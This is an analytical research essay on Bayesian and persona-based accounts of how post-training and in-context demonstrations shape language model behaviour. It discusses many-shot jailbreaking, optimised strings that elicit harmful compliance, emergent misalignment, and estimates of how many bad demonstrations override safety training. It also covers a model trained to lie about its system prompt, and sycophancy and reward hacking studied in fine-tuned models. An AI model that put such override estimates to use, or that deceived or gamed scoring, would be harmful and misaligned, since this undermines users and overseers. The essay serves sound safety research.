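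The Bayesian framing also allows a prior that rules out some texts entirely. Korbak and colleagues describe a target distribution that gives zero probability to every text containing a curse word and leaves the relative odds of all other texts unchanged, so no prompt could make a curse word possible. But they distinguish this target from the training meant to reach it, and note that a network may be unable to represent the target.

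In practice the penalty may matter less than the theorem suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a set distance from the original. Early stopping also keeps the shift finite, but a model stopped early is not guaranteed to have the Bayesian form. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning also lacks this guarantee, because its objective measures only the distance to the training data and the original model is just the starting point.

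Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their framing doesn't yet explain why, in real training runs, reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The formula partly explains this pattern. If rewards under the original model follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, lowering λ moves the optimum so that the reward gained is σ · √(2 · KL), matching the observed pattern. But a run with a fixed λ doesn't have to pass through those optima, so this explanation is suggestive at best.

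### Replies are not personas

The derivation describes which replies a model gives to a prompt and does not include personas. To add them, suppose the original model is a mixture of personas with weights w. Multiplying the mixture by exp(r/λ) raises or lowers each persona's weight according to the average of exp(r/λ) over that persona's replies. It also shifts each persona's replies towards high reward.

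The second effect, the change in each persona's behavior, can be much larger than the first. Suppose the manipulator complies with a harmful request 90% of the time and the Assistant 1% of the time, and training applies the same 20-nat shift towards refusing. Averaged over its responses, the manipulator's weight is multiplied by about 0.1 · exp(20) and the Assistant's by about 0.99 · exp(20), so the manipulator's odds relative to the Assistant fall by a factor of 9.9, or 2.3 nats. The manipulator's rate of compliance falls much further, from 90% to about once in 54 million attempts. Two sentences of evidence for the manipulator in the prompt would restore its odds, but it would still almost always refuse the request.

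*R²A* (2026) divides a model's behaviour into persona selection (the probability of each persona given the task and instructions) and persona realization (what the model does once it has that persona). In the calculation above, reinforcement learning mostly changed realization. *R²A* uses the split only to describe behaviour and does not claim that a network contains two separate modules.

Real training doesn't reach the optimum on every prompt, and the formula doesn't cover prompts on which training never gave a reward. The network's behaviour on those prompts depends on how it generalises, and the persona hypothesis is a proposal about how it does so.

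### The persona selection model

The most explicit version of the proposal is the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published on Anthropic's alignment blog in February 2026. In this account, the personas a model learns in pretraining include competing hypotheses about the Assistant, which could be helpful, rude or manipulative. Training on an input x with an output y strengthens the hypotheses under which the Assistant would answer x with y, and weakens those under which it would do the opposite. Training still leaves a distribution over hypotheses, which the text of a conversation narrows further. Marks and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaks, prompts filled with examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests, as overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

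One of their examples concerns a model that must keep its system prompt confidential. A developer could train it to answer that it doesn't know what its system prompt is, or that it can't say. Both replies protect the secret, but the first is a lie. If liars would give that reply, say, fifty times as often as honest characters, each such training example adds ln 50, or 3.9 nats, to the log-odds that the Assistant is a liar, and the lying should show up in unrelated conversations. They use the same logic to explain emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on narrow bad examples makes a model broadly harmful, and inoculation prompting, where an instruction requesting the bad behaviour makes that behaviour weaker evidence of bad character.

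The evidence can be a description of behavior as well as a demonstration of it. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues (2023), who fine-tuned a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its fine-tuning data included no demonstrations of this.

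Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant's character explains all of a model's behaviour, or that post-training teaches no new abilities. They also don't claim that the Assistant is one coherent persona in every context. This weakens the one-for-one prediction, which depends on a single character behind all the data. A model can also fall out of character, as when a request to repeat one word many times ends in text resembling pretraining data, or it can simulate the Assistant badly.

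These concessions are reasonable, but together they make the model hard to refute. Optimisation can find nonsense strings that make a language model comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute this to bugs in the simulation, since the strings hardly look like evidence about anyone's character. A commenter asked why the string couldn't have changed the character instead. Without an independent way to recognise a bug, it's difficult to tell which explanation is right.

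Another commenter objected that most of the supporting results could have come out the other way and still counted as support. Most people who write insecure code are careless and well-meaning, so if training on such code had left models harmless, the base rates would have explained that just as well. A coauthor replied that base rates drop out when we compare the fine-tuned model with the original. This is right about the direction of the change, because the prior log-odds are the same for both models and cancel. The size depends on the likelihood ratio, which neither of them estimated, and predicting only the direction is a fairly weak test.

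### How much the character explains

The authors are unsure how complete the model is, and they describe a range of views. At one end is the "masked shoggoth", an alien creature from a popular meme. On this view, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant for its own reasons, much as an actor could have Hamlet argue for higher pay for actors. At the other end is the "operating system" view, on which the network is a neutral simulation engine and any goals belong to the Assistant inside the simulation. Between them is a "router", a simple mechanism for choosing which persona to show. A router trained to keep users engaged could try out personas until one held the user's attention, even if none of the personas wanted to keep users engaged.

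The strict operating system view comes closest to the Bayesian account. It holds that "fine-tuning = conditioning": the trained network makes the original network's predictions under revised beliefs about who is speaking. The paper that describes this view calls it somewhat too strong for the evidence.

Some of that evidence does favour the simulation engine. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, it continued the line as part of a programming notebook file, as a pretrained model might. But in another test, the Assistant's preferences affected what the model wrote as the user. A user's message promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 an easy probability problem if a coin came up heads and a request to help poison a city's water supply if it came up tails. Asked to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails"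 1% of the time, whereas its pretrained version typically gave each about 50% across 50 variants.

A posterior over who is speaking doesn't obviously produce that. Defenders of the operating system view can answer that the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the network writes, and defenders of the shoggoth view can answer that the network itself has taken on the preferences. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations do much to settle the matter.

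### What else training could change

Training could shift the prior, but it could also change the likelihoods (what each persona tends to write), the set of personas, or behaviour in some contexts only. Each change would affect the model's response to a prompt differently.

The calculation with the refusing manipulator already included a change in the likelihoods. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) gives some experimental reason to take seriously the possibility that training changes the likelihoods as well as the prior. Its experiments fine-tuned five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and compared how often a persona appeared in the training domain with how often it appeared on other topics. When the updates covered the full model, the two rates often followed a straight line after a probit transformation, which stretches out rates near 0% and 100%. We'd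 expect roughly this if one underlying shift drove both rates. But when the updates were limited to three neighbouring layers, an unsafe persona spread beyond the training domain more steeply from early layers than from late ones. An ideal Bayesian's posterior depends on the prior and the data, so where the update occurs in the network shouldn't matter. Training late layers may mostly change how a persona writes about the training topic and have little effect on which persona the model adopts.

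The objection that post-training creates new traits and skills is about which personas the model could represent beforehand. No character in the pretraining data knows Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, yet Claude learns it. Marks and colleagues reply that the network learns that the Assistant, which it still treats as a character, knows this syntax. This is a reasonable description of the character, but it isn't strictly Bayesian. If no persona with that skill existed before post-training, its prior probability was zero, and training examples couldn't have raised it. A defender could say that pretraining already gave some tiny probability to an assistant who knows each possible syntax, but then the account would be consistent with the model learning any skill.

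The evidence is mixed on how much post-training adds. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for persona traits, taken from the network's activations at early pretraining checkpoints, still steer the same traits in the fully post-trained model. It concludes that pretraining sets the persona while "post-training only tunes its volume". The experiment shows that old directions survive, but post-training could also add new ones. Marks and colleagues mention work that found features specific to post-trained models, under 1% of the total in one setting. They also cite a study in which small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch. In another study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining, which fits the idea that post-training mostly draws out abilities the model already has.

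More reinforcement learning could make a model's behaviour depend less on the personas learned in pretraining. Marks and colleagues expect that scaling up post-training will give networks more opportunity to learn behaviour that no persona supplies, though they hadn't noticed their persona-based account becoming less useful for predicting behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. A commenter who drew on the AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of rapid AI progress, expects heavy training on long tasks to distort the Assistant until it resembles no character from pretraining. If that happens, the pretraining prior will be of little use for predicting how the model behaves, even if the model still acts as some descendant of the Assistant.

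Training can also change behaviour in some contexts and not others. In an example from Marks and colleagues, pretraining has produced two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer then trains the model to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could turn Alice into a liar, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case the denial is sincere. Switching leaves both characters as they were and changes only when each one appears.

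*The Persona Hierarchy Model* examined this kind of spread in 120 fine-tuned models. Its experiments trained four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or praising users before solving their problems, under 15 system prompts. They measured narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its rate under other prompts. Before training, they also measured the distance between the network's activations under each prompt and those under the default prompt. Behaviours trained under more distant prompts tended to be narrower, with a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

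An intervention partly supports a causal reading. After training that made the model's replies under a "playful" prompt match its default replies on ordinary web text, the narrowness of later training under that prompt fell from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy and from 18.5 to about zero for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins.

An ideal Bayesian could produce the same pattern. The training examples are evidence about the character that the training prompt calls up. They barely move the Assistant's log-odds if that character is very unlike the Assistant, and move them more if the two are close. A single b for the whole model is then too simple, because training has moved the prior by different amounts under different system prompts. The number of demonstrations needed to overturn a trained behaviour would also vary with the system prompt.

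## Learning curves before and after post-training

A learning curve shows how probable a behaviour is after each number of demonstrations, from zero to as many as the model can read. A lower prior only shifts the curve to the right, while a lower evidence rate makes it less steep. Comparing curves from before and after post-training is therefore a fairly direct way to find out whether it changed the prior, the evidence rate or both.

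Arora and colleagues compared learning curves before and after post-training, first on small networks whose pretraining data they controlled and then on models from Google and Meta. They concluded that post-training mostly lowers the prior, but some of their tables fit poorly with that conclusion. In a later experiment, the right kind of training flattened the curve almost completely.

### A formula for the curve

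Arora and colleagues start with a set of tasks, each with a prior probability and a fixed probability of producing each possible example. A Bayesian model reads n examples, updates the probability of each task, and uses the updated probabilities to predict the next example. But a learning curve averages over many prompts, and averaging Bayes' rule over random examples gives no simple formula.

They avoid the problem by assuming that all the demonstrations in a prompt are identical. There is then only one possible prompt of each length, so there is nothing to average over. The probability of n demonstrations under a task is the probability of one demonstration raised to the power n. With all the rival tasks grouped together, the curve is

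p(n) = [ρ⁺ · (P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻ · (P⁻)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ⁺ · (P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻ · (P⁻)^(Kn)]

p(n) is the probability the model assigns to the next correct example after n demonstrations. ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the prior probabilities of the demonstrated task and its rivals, and P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities of one example under each. The efficiency coefficient K lets each demonstration count as more or less than one full update, because real examples contain many tokens and some are more informative than others.

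This is the blend of two concepts from the worked example in a new notation. If q(n) is the posterior probability of the demonstrated task, then

p(n) = P⁺ · q(n) + P⁻ · [1 − q(n)]

log-odds of q(n) = ln(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + n · K · ln(P⁺/P⁻)

So the first term is b, and the evidence rate is K · ln(P⁺/P⁻). With a prior of 1 in 1,000, P⁺ = 0.9, P⁻ = 0.3 and K = 1, each demonstration triples the odds. The curve starts at 0.30, reaches 0.71 after seven demonstrations and 0.89 after ten, and levels off at 0.9.

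The prior and K affect the curve in the same way as the prior and the evidence rate did in the worked example. Lowering P⁺ also lowers the curve's ceiling, so even a model certain of the task would produce the behaviour less often.

Real demonstrations differ from each other, so assuming they are identical distorts the estimate of K. Suppose the model's behavior shifts after five demonstrations in one prompt and after thirty in another. Both curves may be steep, but their average rises slowly. A K fitted to the average then understates how much each demonstration contributes in any one prompt.

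### Five artificial sources

Arora and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style networks on the kind of artificial text that Xie and colleagues designed, with documents drawn in equal proportions from five hidden Markov models. The networks had between 1 and 16 layers, and the largest had 114 million parameters. They used about the same amount of computation to train each network. Each test prompt was a string of short sequences from one of the five hidden Markov models. Networks with only one or two layers didn't learn from the prompt at all, so the averages exclude them.

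The Bayesian formula was compared with three alternatives that involve no assumptions about beliefs. The first is a power law, in which the negative logarithm of the probability equals a constant plus a term proportional to n raised to a negative power. The second is a bounded power law, which also levels off when there are few demonstrations. The third is an S-shaped logistic curve in the logarithm of n. The error in the table is the typical miss divided by the average probability, so 0.05 means a typical miss of about 5% of that average.

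| Formula | Parameters for five sources | Error when fitted to the whole curve | Error when predicting the rest from the first 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 16 | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| Power law | 15 | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| Logistic | 20 | 0.027 | 0.081 |
| Bounded power law | 20 | 0.027 | 0.114 |
| Bayesian, no shared parameters | 31 | 0.027 | 0.182 |

All the formulas fit a complete curve about equally well, but the Bayesian formula is better at predicting the rest of the curve from its first 5%. Prediction is arguably the more useful test, because a developer who has tried fifty demonstrations would like to know what a thousand would do.

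However, given the first 10% of each curve, the power law predicts better than the formula in networks with eight or more layers. The last row also complicates the Bayesian reading. A full Bayesian model of five sources needs a separate probability for each source's examples under every other source. Arora and colleagues reduced the number of parameters by setting some of these probabilities equal. Without that simplification, the formula predicts worse than every competitor. The good result in the first row is therefore due partly to having few parameters, as well as to Bayes' rule.

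The fitted parameters provide a different kind of support. The training data gave every source the same prior, and the fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal. K also rose with example length, as it should if longer examples carry more evidence. A power law has no parameter that can be checked against the training data in this way.

### Fine-tuning the small networks

Next, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on text from one of the five sources and refitted the formula. The amount of fine-tuning text ranged from 1% to 100% of the text in five passes through the pretraining data. If fine-tuning changes only beliefs about which source the text came from, the priors should change and the probabilities of examples under each source should stay the same.

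This is partly what happened. Past a certain amount of fine-tuning, the fitted prior shifted abruptly to the favoured source, and this took more fine-tuning in larger networks. With heavier fine-tuning, the network also gave lower probability to each example from the four disfavoured sources, even when the prompt had made the source clear. In the Bayesian account this is a change in the likelihoods, and more demonstrations from a disfavoured source could not make up for it.

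An earlier version of the experiment exaggerated the differences between network sizes because it trained all the networks for the same number of steps, which left the small ones undertrained. Equalising the computation removed some of these differences, but the prior still shifted later in larger networks. Even the largest network here is tiny by current standards, so this result is weak evidence that larger commercial models resist fine-tuning.

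They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred text more likely relative to the other. DPO damaged the per-example probabilities of all five sources, including the favoured one. This can happen because DPO rewards only the gap between the two texts, which a network can widen by lowering both probabilities, as long as it lowers the rejected text's more. In the derivation by Korbak and colleagues, text with the highest reward always gains probability, so here DPO led the networks away from the Bayesian optimum.

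All four formulas fit worse as training went on. In the 16-layer network, the Bayesian formula's error rose from 0.029 after the lightest supervised fine-tuning to 0.113 after the heaviest, and DPO raised it from 0.050 to 0.117. The other three formulas' errors rose by similar amounts. The fitted priors are therefore least reliable after heavy training, when we most want to know what training did.

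### Seven real models

Arora and colleagues then fitted the same formulas to seven Gemma and Llama models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that were instruction-tuned (post-trained to follow requests). The six datasets were two sets of reasoning questions, three personality quizzes (on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy), and a set of harmful requests, for which they measured the probability that the model would begin to comply. For each model and dataset, they built 50 prompts that filled the context window. They discarded the last 10% of each curve because many models got worse near the end of the window.

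The average errors were 0.160 for the logistic curve, 0.163 for the Bayesian formula, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, but the logistic curve's small advantage over the Bayesian formula was.

The formulas fit worst on the harmful requests, where a safety engineer would most want to use them. Averaged over the seven models, the Bayesian formula's error was about 0.62 on this set and about 0.07 on the other five. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the error on harmful requests was 1.2, so the formula typically missed by more than the average probability itself. Some of this error may come from dividing by a small number, since a well-trained model rarely complies, but the logistic curve did no better on these requests.

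Finally, they compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning lowered the fitted prior of unsafe behaviour on both the personality quizzes and the harmful requests, but the posterior still rose to near certainty with enough demonstrations. They took this as evidence that instruction tuning "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge".

The appendix makes this hard to accept as stated. It lists the other fitted parameters, and they changed too.

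| Dataset | K, base | K, instruction-tuned | P⁺, base | P⁺, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |

(The quizzes have two values of P⁺ because the fit covers both the trait and its opposite.)

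On the quizzes, K fell to between a quarter and two fifths of its earlier value. This doesn't show whether the evidence rate fell, because that rate also depends on P⁻, which the appendix doesn't list. If P⁻ for Machiavellianism was 0.40 in the base model and 0.35 in the tuned one, the evidence rate would be 0.07 in both, because the higher P⁺ would make up for the lower K. With a different P⁻, the rate could have fallen by half.

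On harmful requests, the ceiling, P⁺, fell from 0.85 to 0.39 after post-training. Taken at face value, this means the tuned model would begin to comply less than half the time even after unlimited demonstrations, so training did more than lower the prior. K more than doubled, which is the direction Wolf and colleagues conjectured from their Llama 2 measurements, where post-training seemed to make the unwanted persona rarer but easier to recognise. The formulas fit this dataset so badly, however, that I would not rely on either number.

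The saturating posterior is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the formula, q(n) must approach 1 whenever P⁺ exceeds P⁻ and K is positive, and the fitting procedure forces P⁻ to stay below P⁺. The result that context eventually overrides the prior was therefore largely built into the method. The data can show how soon this happens and whether the measured curves rise within the context window. They did rise, and Arora and colleagues report that instruction tuning failed to protect the model against long runs of bad examples.

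### Why equal fits prove little

A Bayesian learner choosing between two concepts produces an S-shaped learning curve. Many other mechanisms do too, such as a network that copies patterns more strongly the more often they appear. If a logistic curve fits as well as the Bayesian formula, the formula's good fit gives us little reason to prefer the Bayesian explanation.

The formulas disagree about long prompts. Suppose a model is 10 percentage points short of its ceiling after 20 demonstrations and 5 points short after 40. Under the Bayesian formula, the gap shrinks roughly exponentially, halving every 20 demonstrations, so it is about 1.3 points at 80 demonstrations and 0.08 at 160. If the gap instead shrinks as a power of n, it halves each time the number of demonstrations doubles, so it is 2.5 points at 80 and 1.25 at 160. The formulas agree exactly at 20 and 40 demonstrations and differ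 by about a percentage point at 80 and 160, which would be easy to miss in noisy data from 50 prompts.

Arora and colleagues call the Bayesian interpretation "compatible" with their results and don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners. A stronger test would change a network's prior by a known amount and check that the fitted prior changes by the same amount while the other fitted parameters stay the same. Recovering the equal priors in the artificial dataset is a start, but a formula that defaulted to equal priors would also have passed.

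### Training that flattens the curve

In earlier experiments with long runs of bad examples, fine-tuning raised the intercept of the learning curve (its starting level) but left its slope unchanged. That would mean training delays the behaviour without preventing it. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that a different training set changes the slope too.

The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and about 4,000 training examples. Some examples were long contexts in which an assistant repeatedly answers harmful questions or insults the user, followed by an appropriate final reply. Training computed the loss only on that final reply, to teach the model to behave well after a misleading context. The other examples were ordinary conversations, plus a few number-sequence puzzles to preserve the model's ability to learn from examples.

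They also tested input cleaning, in which the company running the model removes formatting that could make a user's text look like the assistant's own words. The test contexts held up to 48 bad examples, and they measured how improbable a bad reply to the next question was under the model. When this improbability is plotted against the number of examples, with both on logarithmic scales, the slope is negative if bad replies become more probable as examples are added and zero if further examples have no effect.

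| Test set | Slope with cleaned input, before fine-tuning | Slope with cleaned input, after | Appropriate replies without cleaned input, before | Appropriate replies without cleaned input, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | −0.022 | −0.013 | 54–56% | 98% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | −0.003 | +0.003 | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | −0.007 | +0.001 | 78–79% | 96% |
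| Insults | −0.013 | +0.005 | 3–4% | 97–100% |

The percentages come from the longest contexts, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo as judges. Training used other examples from set 1 and from the insults, while sets 2 and 3 were new to the model. Fine-tuning without cleaned input also flattened the slope significantly on all four sets.

The fine-tuned model could still learn from its context. On a task where it had to work out from examples alone how to label strings of ones and zeros, it did as well as the original. It refused fewer harmless requests than the original and scored 7.73 out of 10 on a standard conversation test, against 7.85, a difference that was not statistically significant. Its style was somewhat worse, as judges usually preferred the original model's replies in long ordinary conversations.

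Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier work to the variety in their training set, which included contexts of the kind that input cleaning leaves behind. Without those contexts, the fine-tuned model didn't generalise beyond its training data. So the earlier result may hold for the training the earlier researchers tried but not for training in general.

### Does context still always win?

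Whether enough bad examples can still make the fine-tuned model fail depends on which slope you look at. On set 1 the slope stayed negative after fine-tuning, so they should. Ackerman and Panickssery project that failures would begin at around 256 examples, or about 32,000 tokens. That is four times this model's context window, but many newer models have much longer ones.

On the other sets, the slope was zero or slightly positive, so extrapolating gives no crossover at any length. The theorem that enough context outweighs finite training assumes a fixed positive weight w on the misbehaving component and a minimum amount of evidence per sentence. After fine-tuning, at least one of these assumptions apparently no longer holds.

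If an exact mixture gives the misbehaving component weight w, the log-probability it assigns to text written by that component can be at most log(1/w) below the component's own. Suppose each bad reply has 100 tokens and the model's shortfall stays at 0.1 nats per token. The shortfall is then 10 nats per reply and 480 nats over 48 replies, so w could be no larger than exp(−480). If the shortfall per token doesn't shrink over thousands of replies, it's simpler to conclude that the network no longer contains that component.

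A defender of the Bayesian account could reasonably answer that this training may have given the model a new hypothesis, that long runs of bad examples come before a normal, well-behaved reply. Bad examples would then be about equally likely whether or not the next reply will be bad, so they would provide almost no evidence about it. The model's beliefs would still follow Bayes' rule, but training would have changed how the model interprets the examples. I think this is probably the right way to describe the result, though it gives up the claim that training changes only the prior.

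The experiment covers only one small model with a context window of 8,192 tokens, and a slope that stays flat for 48 examples could still turn downwards with more. Ackerman and Panickssery think this is unlikely, because the slope didn't change in earlier work on larger models with hundreds of examples. But those models hadn't had this training, so their slopes are weak evidence of how long its effect lasts.

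### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have directly repeated either experiment on the models of 2026. But several newer studies measure how post-training changes a model's response to context, and most find that it changes more than just the model's prior.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman et al., 2025) compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. Its tasks require a model to override its expectations, for example by predicting one person's survey answers from that person's earlier answers. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of ability, where examples only remind the model of something it can already do, instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

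Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may create very strong priors that examples don't easily override, though they offer other explanations too. Their main results average over different numbers of examples, so they don't show whether a learning curve starts rising late or climbs slowly. Results from a survey task with up to 21 earlier answers suggest a further effect. After tuning, Gemma's accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but its average log loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. The tuned model picked the right answer almost as often and was far too confident when it was wrong. A lower prior on the right concept could produce some of this, but so could training that makes every prediction more confident.

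Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, separated two effects of post-training in small networks. The networks predicted labels that followed either a simple threshold rule or a richer rule with an upper and a lower limit. Post-training can make a network slow to shift its predictions toward the richer rule. The post-training data moved the prior, while the training objective changed how sharp the predictions were. When a network seemed to have lost its response to evidence for the richer rule, that response could still be read from its internal activations, and further training could largely recover it.

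That last result bears on the common claim that fine-tuning changes which skill a model uses and leaves the old skill in place. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) found a similar result in full-sized language models. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly every neutral question. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when the prompt explicitly told them to.

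Training that changes only the prior could produce this sequence. If the two sides start out equally likely and an instruction shifts the log-odds by 5 nats, then a training shift of 2 nats in the opposite direction would change the default, but the model would still usually follow the instruction. After a training shift of 8 nats, it usually would not.

Dierking and colleagues studied Llama models that had almost completely stopped following instructions opposing their trained default. The models had also lost the ability to identify which of two answers matched the instructed view. The researchers briefly trained them to identify matching answers for both sides. Success at following instructions rose from near zero to over 90%, and the trained default largely survived. In log-odds terms, the retraining restored the weight of the instruction and left the prior roughly unchanged. If the two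 can vary independently, a model's default behaviour is a poor guide to how easily its context can change that behaviour.

They point out that the identification questions and the instructions used similar wording, so the improvement may partly be transfer between two similar tasks. The results also come from instructions, and a curve built from demonstrations might behave differently.

Other results also suggest that training affects how much a model takes from its context:

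- *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning made Llama and OLMo models rely more on contexts that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question. Preference training then shifted these tendencies depending on the preference data. Two passages with the same content could therefore have different evidence rates, and post-training would have set the difference.
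- *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) measured learning curves before and after training on the task of continuing a mathematical function. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning reduced the error at every number of examples, bringing it closer to that of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian method for predicting functions.
- *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) compared 13 models that had reasoning or mathematics training with their base models. Late in a passage, 12 of the 13 relied less on how common each token is in general, by between 2.5% and 79%. This is a prior over tokens, so it may say little about personas, but here post-training made models depend less on a prior once they had plenty of context.

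## Predicting the point at which context wins

A developer who knew a model's prior log-odds, evidence rate and discount exponent could calculate how many demonstrations it would take to override the model's training. Bigelow and colleagues built a formula for this and tested its predictions in a study posted in November 2025 and revised in March 2026. They changed the prior by activation steering rather than training, so how far their results apply to training depends on how similar the two methods are.

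### The formula

The whole model is one equation:

log [P(c | x) / P(c′ | x)] = a·m + b + g·N^(1−d)

Here c is the target persona and c′ is everything else. N is the number of demonstrations in the prompt, g is the evidence from the first one, and d is the discount exponent. The steering strength is m, and a converts it into log-odds. The prior log-odds, b, is the only term left when there are no demonstrations and no steering, so it is also the log-odds of the persona's answer without them.

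The demonstration term is based on a scoring rule from research on how people learn rules from examples. Under this rule, a concept loses a fixed amount of log-likelihood for each demonstration whose answer contradicts it. In these experiments every demonstration gives the persona's answer, so only the rival loses log-likelihood, and the evidence for the persona grows in proportion to N.

Real models respond less than that to long prompts. Earlier experiments found that a model's log loss on the nth demonstration falls towards a floor, exceeding it by A/n^d. Over N demonstrations, this excess adds up to A·N^(1−d)/(1−d). Bigelow and colleagues let the evidence grow at the same rate, as g·N^(1−d), where g = A/(1−d). If d = 0.5 and g = 1, the first demonstration adds 1 nat and the hundredth adds about 0.05.

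This discount doesn't follow from Bayes' rule, and with d below 1 the excess loss eventually exceeds the limit for an exact mixture. A defender of the Bayesian account could reply that the demonstrations overlap, since the fiftieth statement about manipulating people reveals little that the first forty-nine didn't. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) reuses the formula and likewise attributes the exponent to correlated observations.

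The formula also equates the probability of the persona's answer with the posterior probability of the persona. This is strictly correct only if the rival never gives that answer, in which case a single demonstration would rule the rival out. Suppose a model gives the persona's answer 0.25% of the time without any demonstrations. If the model updated exactly, and the persona always gave that answer, the first demonstration would provide at least 6 nats of evidence for the persona. The parameter g is therefore best read as a measure of how strongly the network responds to demonstrations, and it cannot be calculated from the personas' answers alone.

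### Why steering counts as a prior

The steering term relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network stores each concept as a direction in its activations, with the directions for different concepts nearly at right angles. If so, a simple classifier can compute the log-odds of a concept from a weighted sum of the activations. Adding m copies of the concept's direction raises this sum by a·m, whatever the initial activations.

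Because the shift is the same for every input, Bigelow and colleagues treat it as a change to the prior. The algebra doesn't require this reading. A fixed sentence placed before every prompt, always contributing the same 2 nats, would have an identical effect, and we would normally call that sentence evidence. Still, calling the shift a change to the prior seems reasonable because, like a prior, it doesn't depend on what the user writes.

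### What the discount does to the crossover point

Setting the log-odds to zero and solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / g]^(1/(1−d))

This is the discounted crossover formula from the theorems, with steering added to the prior. The table takes g = 1 and no steering.

| Prior log-odds b | Probability of the persona's answer with no demonstrations | N* without a discount | N* with d = 0.5 |
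|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.25% | 6 | 36 |
| −8 | 0.034% | 8 | 64 |
| −12 | 0.0006% | 12 | 144 |

Moving b from −6 to −12 makes the persona about 400 times rarer. Without the discount, the user needs only six more demonstrations to outweigh that change. With d = 0.5, the user needs 108 more, and lowering b by another 6 nats would require a further 180, because each nat of training delays the crossover by more than the last.

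With the discount, longer training also raises the crossover by more. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, ten times as much training might eventually shift b by only 2.3 nats. Starting from b = −12, that moves the crossover from 144 demonstrations to about 205 with the discount, and from 12 to about 14 without it. A script could easily supply the sixty extra demonstrations, but typing them by hand would be tedious.

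Steering also has larger effects under the discount. If a steering vector adds 2 nats in favour of the persona, N* falls from 36 to 16 when b is −6 and from 144 to 100 when b is −12.

### Five questionnaires and a sentiment task

The main experiments used five sets of 1,000 questions, one each on psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asked whether a statement was something the model would say. The persona's answer was "Yes" to half of the questions and "No" to the other half, so a model that just copied the most common answer would not look like the persona.

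Each demonstration was a question and its persona-matching answer, formatted as an exchange between a user and an assistant. Bigelow and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 128 and drew 100 random sequences for each setting. They measured the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" directly, so they could detect a rare answer without sampling many responses.

To make a steering vector, they took the average activation over examples showing the behaviour and subtracted the average over contrasting examples. They added the vector at the one layer where it had the most effect, which was layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each persona and network, they fitted a, b, g and d to 725 averages, one for each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 prompt lengths. To test the fit, they left out about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted their results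 from the remaining data.

| Test | Correlation with behaviour at held-out steering strengths | Correlation for crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.98 | not reported |
| Traits with a higher prior, such as an interest in science | 0.87 | not reported |
| Sentiment task with permuted labels | 0.96 | not reported |

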